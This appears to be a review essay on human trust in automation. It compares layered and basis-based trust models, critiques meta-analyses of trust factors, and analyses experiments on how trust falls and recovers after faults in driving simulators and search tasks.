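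The situation therefore has more than one role in the model. A heavy workload may change how much a pilot trusts the autopilot, or it may lead the pilot to use the autopilot without trusting it any more than before. Hoff and Bashir also identify environmental conditions that strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance. For example, if an airline's rules require the autopilot above a certain altitude, the pilot's trust has little influence on whether it is on.

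The Army study found no link between trust and reliance. Neither the aviators' propensity to trust nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on (p > 0.48 for both). Their use of the automation depended much more on the task. They switched it on without prompting in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They used it about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable.

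The simulation offered automation when an aviator's performance on a task dropped below a set level. Workload ratings averaged 20.8 when aviators accepted the offer and 15.9 when they did not.

Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, and conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict what aviators will do. However, seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link. The desktop simulation also involved no physical danger, so an aviator might think the automation mediocre and still have no reason to avoid it. Miller and colleagues found a similar gap with the robot. People stopped it at an average of 35 centimetres the first time and 19 the second, but this distance was not significantly related to how much they trusted it.

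Trust sometimes affects behaviour only under certain conditions. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers who trusted the automated car more did much better at a second task in the condition that gave them high situational awareness (a good grasp of what was happening around them). Trust made little difference in the control condition, perhaps because drivers who knew little about the road kept checking it however much they trusted the car. Performance on a second task is only an indirect sign of reliance, but the result suggests that a designer who raises trust without also informing the driver may see little change in behaviour.

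### Where the boundaries blur

*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes the three components as highly interrelated and "not completely separable". Three cases show where the difficulty lies.

A person's career could raise their trust in automation through one layer and lower it through another. Suppose a pilot has used ordinary autopilots for 20 years and is then given one that can also land the aircraft. Experience with similar systems is part of initial learned trust. But Miller and colleagues think that a person's propensity to trust automation reflects the sum of their learning experiences with it. On their account, 20 years of dependable autopilots may also have changed the pilot's disposition, making them readier to trust any machine. The pilot's skill at landing by hand is domain expertise, which is a situational factor. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* adds that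 people may trust automation less when they are experts in the work it does, so this skill could lower the pilot's trust.

The best way to tell learned trust from a change in disposition is probably to check whether the trust carries over to other kinds of automation. If the pilot trusts the new autopilot more than a novice would, but is no readier than the novice to trust a self-driving car, the experience has produced learned trust. If the pilot is readier to trust both, it has probably changed the pilot's disposition. Experience may also have neither effect. In the Army study, aviators who said they often used automation did not trust the simulated automation any more than the others did.

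Researchers disagree about how to classify propensity to trust. Ranes and colleagues measure it as a trait but write that Hoff and Bashir classify it as an initial learned aspect of trust. In the definition that Miller and colleagues quote, however, Hoff and Bashir classify it as dispositional. The two categories are easy to confuse because both describe trust that a person has before using a system, but dispositional trust applies to automation in general, while initial learned trust applies to one system.

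Self-confidence raises a different problem because it can be either a trait or a state. A pilot who is generally confident may still doubt that he or she can land by hand in a strong crosswind, and that doubt makes the autopilot attractive. Hoff and Bashir treat self-confidence as situational, which fits this doubt better than it fits the pilot's general confidence.

Psychologists have handled the same problem with anxiety by asking separately how anxious people generally are and how anxious they feel now. A lasting tendency can also affect trust through a momentary state. In the robot experiment, people with a lower propensity to trust automation felt more anxious beforehand, and this anxiety statistically accounted for their lower initial trust. The participants answered all these questions in one session, so the order of cause and effect is an assumption. A researcher could make the same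 distinction for self-confidence by asking pilots about it on several flights and separating each pilot's average from the changes around it.

In the third case, one event affects both the situational and learned layers. If a gust throws an aircraft off its path at 300 feet and the autopilot corrects late, the pilot's workload and sense of danger rise, which are situational changes. The pilot also learns that the autopilot is slow to correct, which changes learned trust. Driving tasks can also change several states at once. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), complex tasks such as passing through a construction zone tended to lower drivers' trust and raise their perceived risk and workload. Perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest.

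A single rating straight after the gust can't separate the two effects, but a second rating in calm air might. The situational part of the change should disappear once the danger passes, while the learned part should remain until the pilot has new evidence about the autopilot.

Perceived risk is also related to learned trust before a person uses the machine. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) cites a study in which people who perceived more risk in automated vehicles had less initial learned trust. This risk is part of what people believe about the vehicles. Risk in a situation is separate, and it may lower trust itself or only raise the level of trust a person requires.

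### Combining the layers with performance, process and purpose

*Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) lists Lee and See's three bases and Hoff and Bashir's three layers as separate models of trust. The models are compatible, since the layers sort trust by where its variation comes from and the bases sort it by what information about the machine supports it. For example, if a pilot trusts an autopilot more after watching it land well, the change is in the learned layer and is based on performance.

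Kraus's framework, which Miller and colleagues adopt, already combines the two. It sorts the evidence people use when learning to trust a system into performance, process and purpose, and adds reputation and appearance. The bases fit best within learned trust, the layer in which people acquire information about a particular machine. Disposition and situation provide less information themselves, but they can affect what a person assumes or notices about each basis. The entries below use a pilot and an autopilot as an example.

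| | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Expects machines to work until one fails | Assumes that software follows sensible rules | Assumes that manufacturers mean well |
| Situational | Is too busy to check how well the autopilot is holding the centreline | Doubts in strong gusts that the software suits the conditions | Sees that today's flight is outside the intended use |
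| Initial learned | Has heard that it lands well | Has read how it corrects for a crosswind | Has read why the designers built it |
| Dynamic learned | Has watched it land smoothly 20 times | Has worked out why it banked sharply | Has found that it puts caution ahead of punctuality |

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* describes learned trust as a response to the technology's performance, which would leave the process and purpose columns empty in the table's learned rows. This seems too narrow, because a pilot can learn from the manual how the autopilot works and what it is for before seeing it operate.

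The alarm experiment fills in part of the situational row, because the harder task affected ratings of performance and process but not of purpose. A full description of this result needs both schemes, the layers to identify the situation as the source of the change and the bases to identify which beliefs about the alarm it affected.

The combination also helps in choosing a remedy. Suppose two pilots both say they don't trust the autopilot's process. One has never read how it handles a crosswind, and may only need half an hour with the manual. The other knows the software well but doubts it whenever the workload is high. More reading would do little for this pilot, but a simpler display or handing the radio to someone else might help. A single trust score could be the same for both, but repeating the questions under different workloads should show the difference.

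## What factor studies measure and whether the models are static

Lee and See's three bases and Hoff and Bashir's three layers name causes of trust, but the causes are not weighted by importance. A designer therefore cannot use them to choose between a more reliable autopilot, a clearer display and more careful selection of pilots, all of which cost money. Researchers have tried to estimate the weights in a series of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into an average. Most of these meta-analyses come from one group at the University of Central Florida.

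### The weights

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) began with 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010. It used only those that measured trust in a robot as an outcome and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect size, which measures how strongly a factor is associated with trust. It excluded studies of decision aids and other automation without a robot. Ten papers supplied correlations and 11 supplied experimental comparisons.

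One grouping divides the factors into human, robot and environmental ones. Human factors include personality, training and workload. Robot factors include performance, such as reliability, and attributes, such as how humanlike the robot is. Environmental factors include the task and the team's culture. This grouping does not fully match Hoff and Bashir's layers. For example, a heavy workload is a human factor here, but Hoff and Bashir treat it as situational.

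The meta-analysis reports two kinds of effect size. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a factor and trust vary together. The standardised difference, d, is the gap in average trust between two experimental conditions, expressed in standard deviations. Hancock and colleagues follow the convention that an r of 0.25 or a d of 0.50 is medium, and an r of 0.40 or a d of 0.80 is large.

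| Factors | Correlation r (number of studies) | Difference d (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Robot performance has the largest effect of any group of factors in both columns, and Hancock and colleagues conclude that it influences trust the most. The evidence for this ranking is thin. The figures for performance (0.71) and human factors each come from only two experiments, and of the two on human factors, one found almost no effect and the other a large negative one. Robot attributes look almost irrelevant in the correlations but fairly important in the experiments. Hancock and colleagues also write that the confidence interval for the environmental correlation includes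 zero, although they report it elsewhere as 0.02 to 0.20.

The correlations for performance vary widely between studies, and sampling error accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation. If the reported variance is right, some of these correlations must have been negative, because values between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.34 could not vary that much. The average is therefore a poor guide to the correlation for any particular robot.

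Hancock and colleagues warn that too few studies had examined human characteristics to conclude that they do not matter. The research gaps they list include training, self-confidence, propensity to trust and situation awareness, as well as task complexity, multitasking and robots' false alarms.

Later meta-analyses filled some of these gaps. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the method from robots to automation in general, using 164 pairwise effect sizes from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, updated the robot analysis, kept the three categories and found significant factors in each. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Human,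 machine and contextual factors all predicted trust, as did some specific factors, such as the AI's reliability and its resemblance to a person. A shortage of studies probably contributed to the weak result for human factors in 2011, as Hancock and colleagues had suspected.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), finds a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4 percent of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). Designers who rely mainly on explanations to build trust may see little gain.

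All these weights depend on what researchers chose to study and how much they varied it. An experiment comparing a robot that works 95 percent of the time with one that works half the time should find a larger effect of reliability than an experiment comparing 95 percent with 90. Performance may lead the ranking partly because experimenters can easily make a robot fail badly but can't do much to change a participant's personality. In *Trust in AI*, a talk to a National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and suggested that human-AI teaming and context were its least studied parts.

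### Differences between people and changes within one person

In the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled, researchers measured trust almost exclusively by asking people about it once, after the interaction. Such data show how trust differs between people or conditions, but not how one person's trust changes over time. A factor can even be positively related to trust between people and negatively related to it within one person over time, or the reverse.

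Suppose three pilots use the same autopilot and rate their trust in it from 0 to 100 on three occasions. The invented figures below give each pilot's total hours of use and trust rating.

| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 10 hours, trust 40 | 20 hours, trust 36 | 30 hours, trust 32 |
| Pilot B | 40 hours, trust 60 | 50 hours, trust 56 | 60 hours, trust 52 |
| Pilot C | 70 hours, trust 80 | 80 hours, trust 76 | 90 hours, trust 72 |

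In any one month, the pilots with more hours trust the autopilot more. Ten extra hours go with about seven extra points of trust, and the correlation is 1. But each pilot's own trust falls by four points for every ten hours of use. A researcher who surveyed the pilots only in March might predict that ten more hours would raise pilot A's trust from 40 to about 47, but by June it has fallen to 36.

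Both patterns could easily arise together. Pilot C may have liked autopilots from the start and so used this one more, while every pilot noticed small faults with use. Differences between pilots would then mostly reflect how trust affects use, and changes within each pilot would reflect how use affects trust.

Repeated measurement solves the problem only if the analysis separates each pilot's average from the changes around it, as Yamani and colleagues did with a multilevel method. If the researcher collected all nine ratings but ignored which pilot gave them, the correlation would still be 0.87.

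If the researcher assigns the autopilots at random, pilot C's enthusiasm can't explain the result, and a difference between the groups is good evidence that the autopilot caused it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means that about 76 percent of the people with the better autopilot trust it more than the average person with the worse one.

The experiment still shows only the two groups' final levels of trust. Suppose one group sees ten smooth landings and the other sees nine smooth landings and a rough one, and the second group's trust is ten points lower at the end. Its trust may have dropped by ten points at the rough landing and stayed there, or dropped by 40 and mostly recovered. A designer who wants to know how soon a pilot will use the autopilot again needs to know which happened.

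Researchers can move from one kind of claim to the other without noticing. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* treats its correlation as support for the idea that trust rises as explainability increases. That may be true, but the same correlation across people would appear if those who already trusted a system found its explanations clearer. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review that groups factors by trustor, trustee and context, notes that the effect of experience can follow an inverted U. This is also ambiguous, since it could mean that one clinician's trust rises and later falls, or that clinicians with moderate experience trust AI more than both novices and experts do.

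### The argument that factor-based models are static

These limits suggest a broader argument against factor-based models. The models treat trust as fixed, but trust changes while people use a machine, so the models cannot predict when people will rely on it.

The National Academies committee makes a milder version of this argument. It calls for dynamic models that "go beyond eliciting and categorizing the factors" that could affect trust. It accepts that work such as Kaplan and colleagues' meta-analysis is useful for surveying the field, but thinks it may do little to explain how trust evolves in real interactions. The committee offers as an example the marriage research of Gottman and colleagues (2002), who used differential equations to describe how partners communicate and to predict how their marriages would turn out, without depending on a list of the spouses' traits.

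Hardly anyone disputes that trust changes during use. Hancock, whose meta-analyses supply many of the weights, called trust "a dynamic and cybernetic process" in his 2021 talk, meaning roughly that it changes in response to feedback.

Most of the data capture trust at a single moment, but the models are not necessarily static, because a model can describe change before anyone has measured it. Hancock and colleagues drew this distinction in 2011, when they wrote that existing research had mostly looked at trust at one moment and that the factors affecting how trust develops also need study.

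The conclusion is also too strong, because even a plain list of factors can predict some changes in trust if the factors themselves change. If strong gusts lower trust in an autopilot and are forecast for three o'clock, the list predicts lower trust then. But a plain list ignores the order of events. It predicts the same trust for two pilots who have each seen nine smooth landings and one rough one, even if the rough landing came first for one pilot and last for the other. Lee and See cite evidence that order matters, since early unreliability continues to lower trust after the machine has improved. To account for this, a model needs to carry earlier trust forward.

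Adding memory to a trust model would still not be enough to predict reliance. In Ranes and colleagues' study, the Army aviators' reported trust did not predict how long they left the automation on. Even a perfect account of how their trust changed might have been little help in predicting when they used the automation. This problem affects both dynamic and factor-based models of trust.

### The loop in Lee and See's model

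The best reply to the charge that factor models are static is Lee and See's model. Its three bases of trust are one part of a larger diagram, which they describe as a model of a dynamic process.

The diagram is a loop that runs from beliefs to behaviour and back. An operator forms beliefs about the automation from its display and from its reputation among other people. These beliefs lead to trust, then to an intention to rely on the automation, and then to reliance. The automation acts, and the display shows the result, which gives the operator new information. The model is dynamic because trust on each pass through the loop depends on earlier trust and on what has happened since.

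Lee and See made the critics' complaint themselves, 18 years before the National Academies committee did. They objected that most theories of reliance and decision making are static, meaning that they do not consider the passage of time, and recommended differential equations as a remedy.

Distrust can outlast its cause because an operator who avoids a machine after a fault may never see that it works again. Lee and See expect this to depend on what the machine does. An operator can ignore the advice of a system that highlights possible targets on a screen and still see whether it was right, but can't observe how well a pump controller works without letting it run the pump. Lee and See suggest this may be why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment when the automation became more reliable.

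Hancock and colleagues describe what may be a military example of distrust sustaining itself. The US military sent a robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to work safely. Without being used, it could not build up a field record that might have changed their minds. The soldiers may well have been right not to use it, since this kind of distrust can protect people from bad machines as well as keep them from using good ones.

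Designers could address this loop by showing operators what the machine would do, rather than telling them to trust it. For instance, while a pilot lands by hand, a display could show what the autopilot would have done at each moment. The pilot would then have some evidence about the autopilot without relying on it, although weaker evidence than an actual landing by the autopilot would give.

High trust can also sustain itself. Operators who trust a machine highly monitor it less often, so they may miss its occasional faults and trust it even more. Lee and See cite experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people with several tasks often missed failures of highly reliable automation. In another study, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. In a third, participants in a flight simulation took back engine monitoring for ten minutes and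 were much better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards.

These results fit the loop but do not prove it. Lee and See mention another explanation, from Moray (2003), in which operators who check a reliable machine only occasionally are sensibly weighing the effort of checking against the chance of a fault. They could then miss a failure without trusting the machine too much. An experimenter would have to measure trust repeatedly, and see whether it kept rising as operators checked less, to tell the two explanations apart.

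The loop can also amplify small differences between people. Lee and See report that operators in Lee and Moray's 1994 study tended towards either fully automatic or fully manual control, and they think such feedback may explain why people differ so much in their trust. If the loop turned a tiny difference in disposition between two pilots into a large difference in trust, a researcher who surveyed them a year later would find little in their dispositions to explain it. This may be one reason why dispositional factors often look weak in factor studies, although poor measurement and small samples could produce the same result.

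Hoff and Bashir's model also has a loop, in which dynamic learned trust changes during use and then alters reliance. *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, a review of 57 studies, sorts the causes of trust into user-based, context-based and dynamic factors. A category for dynamic factors allows for changes in trust, but it does not by itself explain why trust rises or falls from one day to the next.

### Arrows without rates

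The charge that these models are static holds only in the sense that they describe change in words and arrows without specifying how fast it happens. Lee and See's diagram implies that good performance raises trust and faults lower it, but not by how much. Those amounts can determine whether trust rises or falls overall.

For example, suppose that a smooth landing adds one point to a pilot's trust and that one landing in 20 is rough. Over 20 landings, the pilot's trust rises by nine points if a rough landing subtracts ten, stays level if it subtracts 19, and falls by 11 if it subtracts 30. The arrows are the same in all three cases, so the diagram fits a pilot who comes to trust the autopilot completely, one whose trust stays level, and one who stops trusting it.

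An investigator can therefore explain almost any record of trust after the fact. If trust recovered quickly after a fault, the investigator can say that the pilot kept using the autopilot and saw it work. If trust stayed low, the investigator can say that the pilot stopped using it or watched it more suspiciously. Either explanation may be correct, but the model did not predict whether trust would recover or stay low.

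The loop makes some predictions that could fail. After a fault and a repair, operators who have stopped relying on the machine should regain trust sooner if they can watch it work than if they can't. If trust returned equally fast in both groups, that would count against the idea that distrust persists for lack of evidence. An experimenter could test this without knowing any rates, because the prediction is only about which group recovers first.

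Lee and See also cite estimates of how quickly trust changed in Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated plant. The diagram does not include these estimates, which come from an equation fitted to one group of operators and one kind of automation. A pilot's trust after a rough landing might change much faster or more slowly than a plant operator's trust in a pump, so researchers who add rates to a model also have to state where those rates apply.

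## How trust rises, falls and recovers in experiments

Researchers have to measure the same person's trust more than once to find out how fast it changes. Two operators who give a machine the same trust rating may still react quite differently to a later fault. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists more than two dozen factors that influence trust at a single moment, but finds few experiments on how trust grows or decays from one interaction to the next.

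The paper lists three regularities in the evidence so far. Present trust depends on trust a moment earlier (continuity). Failures change trust more than successes do (negativity bias). An average person's trust settles over repeated interactions with the same machine (stabilisation). Experiments that follow people through a single session partly support all three, but each needs qualifying.

### Faults and take-over requests in a driving simulator

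In one driving-simulator experiment, 31 people sat in a car that drove itself along a motorway and overtook slower traffic. While the car was in control, they played Tetris on a tablet for a prize, and an accident or traffic violation would have reset their score to zero. The experimenters repeatedly paused the simulation, mostly after overtaking manoeuvres, and asked the drivers to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

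All the drivers received two take-over requests, in which the car gave back control because it had reached the limit of what it was designed to handle. For 16 of them, the car also malfunctioned halfway through. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

| Moment of rating | Average trust, no malfunction | Average trust, malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main drive | 4.88 | 5.04 |
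| After the first overtake | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| Just before the first take-over request | 5.51 | 5.53 |
| Just after it | 5.21 | 5.35 |
| After the next overtake | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| After the malfunction (or a normal overtake) | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| After the next overtake | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| After the last overtake | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| After the second take-over request | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| After the car took control again | 5.02 | 5.50 |

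Trust grew while the car worked well. It dipped after the first take-over request and fell further after the malfunction, but recovered both times by the next overtake. After the last overtake, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a single malfunction seems to have done it no lasting harm.

Trust did not recover after the second take-over request. Drivers whose car had not malfunctioned during the main drive finished with trust at 5.02, close to where it began. They may have concluded that the car would keep handing back control, or they may have needed more time, since the experiment ended soon afterwards.

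The questionnaire may have contributed to these changes. The experimenters used a longer version at the start, after the malfunction and at the end, with extra questions about the car's reliability, predictability and competence. Trust also dipped slightly at the midpoint among drivers whose car had just overtaken normally, and the researchers suspect that the extra questions made people more critical. The malfunction probably lowered trust by closer to half a point than the measured 0.63.

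### What the drivers knew beforehand

A second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether drivers react less to a malfunction if they know why it might happen. The experimenters told half of them that large reflective white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These drivers also experienced a malfunction and a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong. There were no take-over requests this time.

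About half of each group then had a malfunction during the main drive. Among the less informed drivers, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and returned to 5.55 at the next rating. Among the informed drivers, it fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, then rose to 5.83. Informed drivers who had no malfunction showed a dip of about the same size at the same point.

The warning did not reduce trust before the main drive either. Informed drivers averaged 5.19 and the others 5.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). This result offers some reassurance, at least for mild faults, to manufacturers who worry that admitting to faults will put customers off.

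The experiment comes close to directly testing Lee and See's claim about robust trust. Two groups began with about equal trust in the same car, but trust fell further in the group that knew less about how it worked. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, information from before the drive (the basis of initial learned trust) changed how drivers interpreted a later event without changing their starting level of trust.

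However, the two groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people. The researchers tested each group separately and found a significant dip and recovery in one and no significant trend in the other. They did not report a test of the difference between the groups, which the conclusion requires.

The informed drivers had received an explanation and experienced a malfunction during practice, so either could have protected their trust. In the first experiment, all drivers had experienced a malfunction during practice without an explanation, and their trust still fell sharply when another malfunction occurred in the main drive. This suggests that the explanation mattered more, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

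### How losses compare with gains

Earlier experiments with simulated plants suggested that trust builds slowly and falls quickly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes one with 60 trials, in which trust in a pump rose mildly while the pump was reliable and dropped steeply after trials 26 and 40.

In the driving data, trust rose by 0.63 points between the first overtake and the seventh in the group without a malfunction, or about a tenth of a point per overtake. In the other group, the malfunction lowered trust by the same amount at once. One failure therefore lowered trust by roughly as much as six successes raised it, or perhaps five if the longer questionnaire exaggerated the fall.

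Trust recovered much faster than it had first grown. A single successful overtake after the malfunction restored 0.68 points, about six times what an overtake normally added. If every success added a fixed amount and every failure subtracted a larger fixed amount, the drivers would have needed about six more overtakes to regain their earlier level of trust, and only three remained.

One explanation is that the drivers had not changed their minds about how well the car could drive. They may have briefly doubted whether it was still working, until the next overtake showed that it was. The malfunction was also harmless and ended in the safe stop the drivers had seen during practice. After a collision, one good overtake might not have restored their trust.

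Experiments that compare a failure with an ordinary success give fairly good evidence of a negativity bias, but they do not show that lost trust always returns slowly. Any equation for trust over time has to allow for both slow growth and quick repair.

### Trust over a session and trust at its end

In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) look for a way to summarise a series of trust ratings in one number. They propose a quantity called trust of entirety, which covers the person's whole experience with the machine. They conclude that the average area under the trust curve captures this quantity better than the final questionnaire that most experimenters use.

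A researcher plots trust against time, measures the area under the line and divides it by the length of the session. If the ratings are evenly spaced, the result is close to their average. Suppose one pilot rates an autopilot at 70 out of 100 after each of four smooth landings and at 40 after a rough fifth one, while a second pilot rates it at 40 every time. A questionnaire given only at the end would record 40 for both pilots, but their averages are 64 and 40.

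The conclusion follows partly from how Yang and colleagues define the quantity, because a measure of the whole session should reflect all of it. The average is better for comparing two autopilots, while the last rating may be better for predicting whether the pilot will use the autopilot on the next approach.

The two numbers differ most when something happens late in the task. Experiments with robots have found that a failure at the end of a task lowers the final rating significantly. Lee and See cite evidence that early unreliability does lasting damage to trust. Both findings could be true, since an early fault can affect how people judge everything that follows, while a late one leaves no time for trust to recover before the questionnaire.

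Yang and colleagues also found that trust of entirety changes at first and eventually stabilises as people keep using a machine. Averaging may explain some of this. In a running average, the hundredth rating has only a hundredth of the weight, so the average would settle even if the person's trust from moment to moment did not. Ratings near the top of a scale also have little room to rise, and one group in the second driving experiment averaged 6.22 out of 7 by the end.

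They also found that greater transparency may weaken the "cry wolf" effect, in which people begin to reject a system because it has given too many false alarms. This fits the driving result, since in both cases people seem to lose less trust over an error if they can see the reason for it.

### Good and poor searchers in different orders

The driving experiments used one car throughout. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had people work with several machines of different quality and varied the order in which the machines appeared.

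Eighty people, most of them of student age, took part online. In each trial they had 20 seconds to explore a hidden grid with a small spotlight and estimate how many odd circles it contained. An automated searcher explored the grid at the same time and then reported a count. One searcher reported all the odd circles it had found, another half, and another a fifth. A searcher's colour indicated how capable it was, although nobody told the participants this. The searchers sometimes swept the grid in rows, sometimes wandered at random, and sometimes went straight to each odd circle.

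Participants rated their trust in the searcher from 1 to 9 after each of 63 trials. For 42 of them, the three searchers alternated from trial to trial. The other 38 worked with one searcher at a time, in blocks of 21 trials.

The order made little difference to the average trust in each searcher. On a scale from 0 (a person's lowest rating) to 1 (their highest), the best searcher averaged 0.53 when the searchers alternated and 0.57 when they came in blocks. The worst averaged 0.18 and 0.22. But capability accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings, so history could still explain much of the rest.

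Dekarske and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of predicting each group's average trust. A regression used only the current searcher's capability, while a time-series model also used earlier ratings and its own earlier errors. They then tested each time-series model on the group it had not been fitted to. Smaller numbers mean better predictions.

| Prediction method | Error when searchers alternated | Error when searchers came in blocks |
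|---|---|---|
| Regression on capability | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Time-series model fitted to the alternating group | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Time-series model fitted to the block group | 0.094 | 0.048 |

Each time-series model beat the regression on its own group, by 31 percent when the searchers alternated and 23 percent when they came in blocks. When each model was tested on the other group, the model from the block group was barely better than regression, and the model from the alternating group was slightly worse. This second comparison is a little unfair to the time-series models, because the researchers fitted a separate regression to each group instead of transferring one between them.

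A model of how people remember should work for both groups, since nothing suggests their memories differed. The poor transfer may mean the models captured features of the experiment instead. Everyone in a group saw the same searchers in the same sequence, and Dekarske and colleagues attribute part of the alternating group's pattern to the study's design. They also warn that the block group's model may fit its data too closely.

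The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that past interactions help predict the next rating, but weak evidence for any particular explanation of how. Giving each participant a different random sequence would separate the effect of memory from the pattern of the trials.

### Three types of trust course

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In another experiment, 130 participants each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. They kept a target centred while watching for threats, with help from a detector that announced "Danger" or "Clear" and was right 62 to 70 percent of the time. They reported their trust 100 times, and the researchers used clustering to group people whose trust followed similar patterns.

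The largest group were Bayesian decision-makers. They adjusted their trust after each result roughly as a statistician would revise an estimate, and they trusted the detector relatively highly throughout. Disbelievers consistently trusted it less. Oscillators changed their ratings so much and so often that their trust was hard to predict. Dekarske and colleagues note that Guo and Yang (2021) and Bhat and colleagues (2022) found the same three types in tasks where simulated robots helped people identify risks in buildings.

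The oscillators are a reason to be cautious about concluding that trust stabilises. If some people's trust rises while others' falls, the changes offset each other, and the average can look steady even though many individuals' trust is still changing.

Before the experiment, the participants had answered a survey covering 28 personal dimensions. Seven of them differed significantly between the groups.

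| Characteristic | What it measures | Group that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Masculinity | Support for traditional views of masculine and feminine traits | Oscillators, highest |
| Positive affect | Cheerfulness, enthusiasm and energy | Oscillators, highest |
| Extraversion | Being outgoing and energetic | Oscillators, highest |
| Neuroticism | Tendency to feel anxiety, anger and frustration | Disbelievers, highest |
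| Intellect | Breadth of interests and imagination | Disbelievers, lowest |
| Performance expectancy | Expectation that autonomous systems will improve one's work | Disbelievers, lowest |
| High expectations | Belief that automation will work almost perfectly | Disbelievers, lowest |

With 28 comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level, one or two differences would probably appear by chance. Seven is well above that, but one or two of the seven may be due to chance.

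Disposition may affect trust in more ways than Hoff and Bashir's category of dispositional trust suggests. Researchers usually look for the effect of a person's overall tendency to trust automation on the first rating, but a trait could also affect how strongly a person reacts to each event. Suppose two pilots start with the same trust in an autopilot and gain one point for every smooth landing. After a rough landing, one loses five points and the other loses 20. They would score the same on a questionnaire before the first flight, yet within a month the second pilot might have stopped using the autopilot.

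This could help explain why findings on personality and trust have been inconsistent. Some earlier research found that extraverts were more likely to trust automation. If extraverts are also more likely to be oscillators, the result of a single survey would depend on when the researcher asked.

The disbelievers fit the usual idea of disposition better, because they differ from the other groups mainly in their low level of trust. A detector that errs on about a third of trials does not deserve much trust, so the disbelievers may have been more rational than the group names suggest. Positive affect is a measure of mood, which Hoff and Bashir's model treats as situational, so the same person might be an oscillator when cheerful and a Bayesian decision-maker when less so.

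It is also unclear whether the types are distinct kinds of people. A clustering method will divide almost any set of curves into groups, even curves that differ only by degree. Dekarske and colleagues cite a driving study by Liu and colleagues (2021) that sorted people into two groups, sceptical and confident. Some oscillators may also have answered carelessly after dozens of identical questions, so that their ratings fluctuated more than their trust did.

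### How well personal characteristics predict the type

The researchers next tried to predict each person's type from the seven characteristics alone. They fitted five standard classification methods to 80 percent of the participants and tested them on the rest. Their preferred method, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), was right 73.1 percent of the time, as were three of the other methods.

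The 73.1 percent accuracy is probably only slightly better than always guessing the most common type. The researchers count 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. If the rest of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision-makers, there were 91 of them, and always guessing that type would be right 70 percent of the time. In a test group of 26 people, 73.1 percent is 19 correct answers, while always guessing Bayesian would give about 18.

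The random forest reportedly identified 20 of the 25 disbelievers and 12 of the 14 oscillators, which would be a much better result. But these 39 people outnumber the test group, so they must include people whose answers the researchers had used to build the model. The seven characteristics also came from the same 130 participants, a further advantage the method would not have with new people.

Liu and colleagues assigned each driver to a group after observing part of their interaction with the car, then used the group to predict the driver's later trust. For designers who want an autopilot to adapt to its pilot, watching how the pilot reacts to the first few faults seems more promising than a personality questionnaire, which they should probably not rely on yet.

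### How asking affects the answer

In all these experiments, people report their trust repeatedly, and being asked may change their answers. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that trust surveys make people judge a machine more critically, because being asked whether they trust it makes them wonder whether they should. The dip in trust among drivers who received the longer questionnaire after a normal overtake fits this suspicion.

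Researchers who ask about trust less often can miss temporary changes. In a case study of an intelligent system that explained itself, people's trust rose at first and later returned to its original level, so asking only at the beginning and the end would have shown no change. Even a rating after every trial can miss changes within the trial. Dekarske and colleagues point out that their ratings cannot show whether trust changed during the search.

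Researchers who ask participants about their trust many times usually shorten the questionnaire to reduce the burden on them. The driving experiments used five or seven of the 12 items in Jian and colleagues' scale, and the grid-search experiment used three statements adapted from it. Altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025). One remedy is to validate the short form separately, as researchers have done with a three-item version of the scale.

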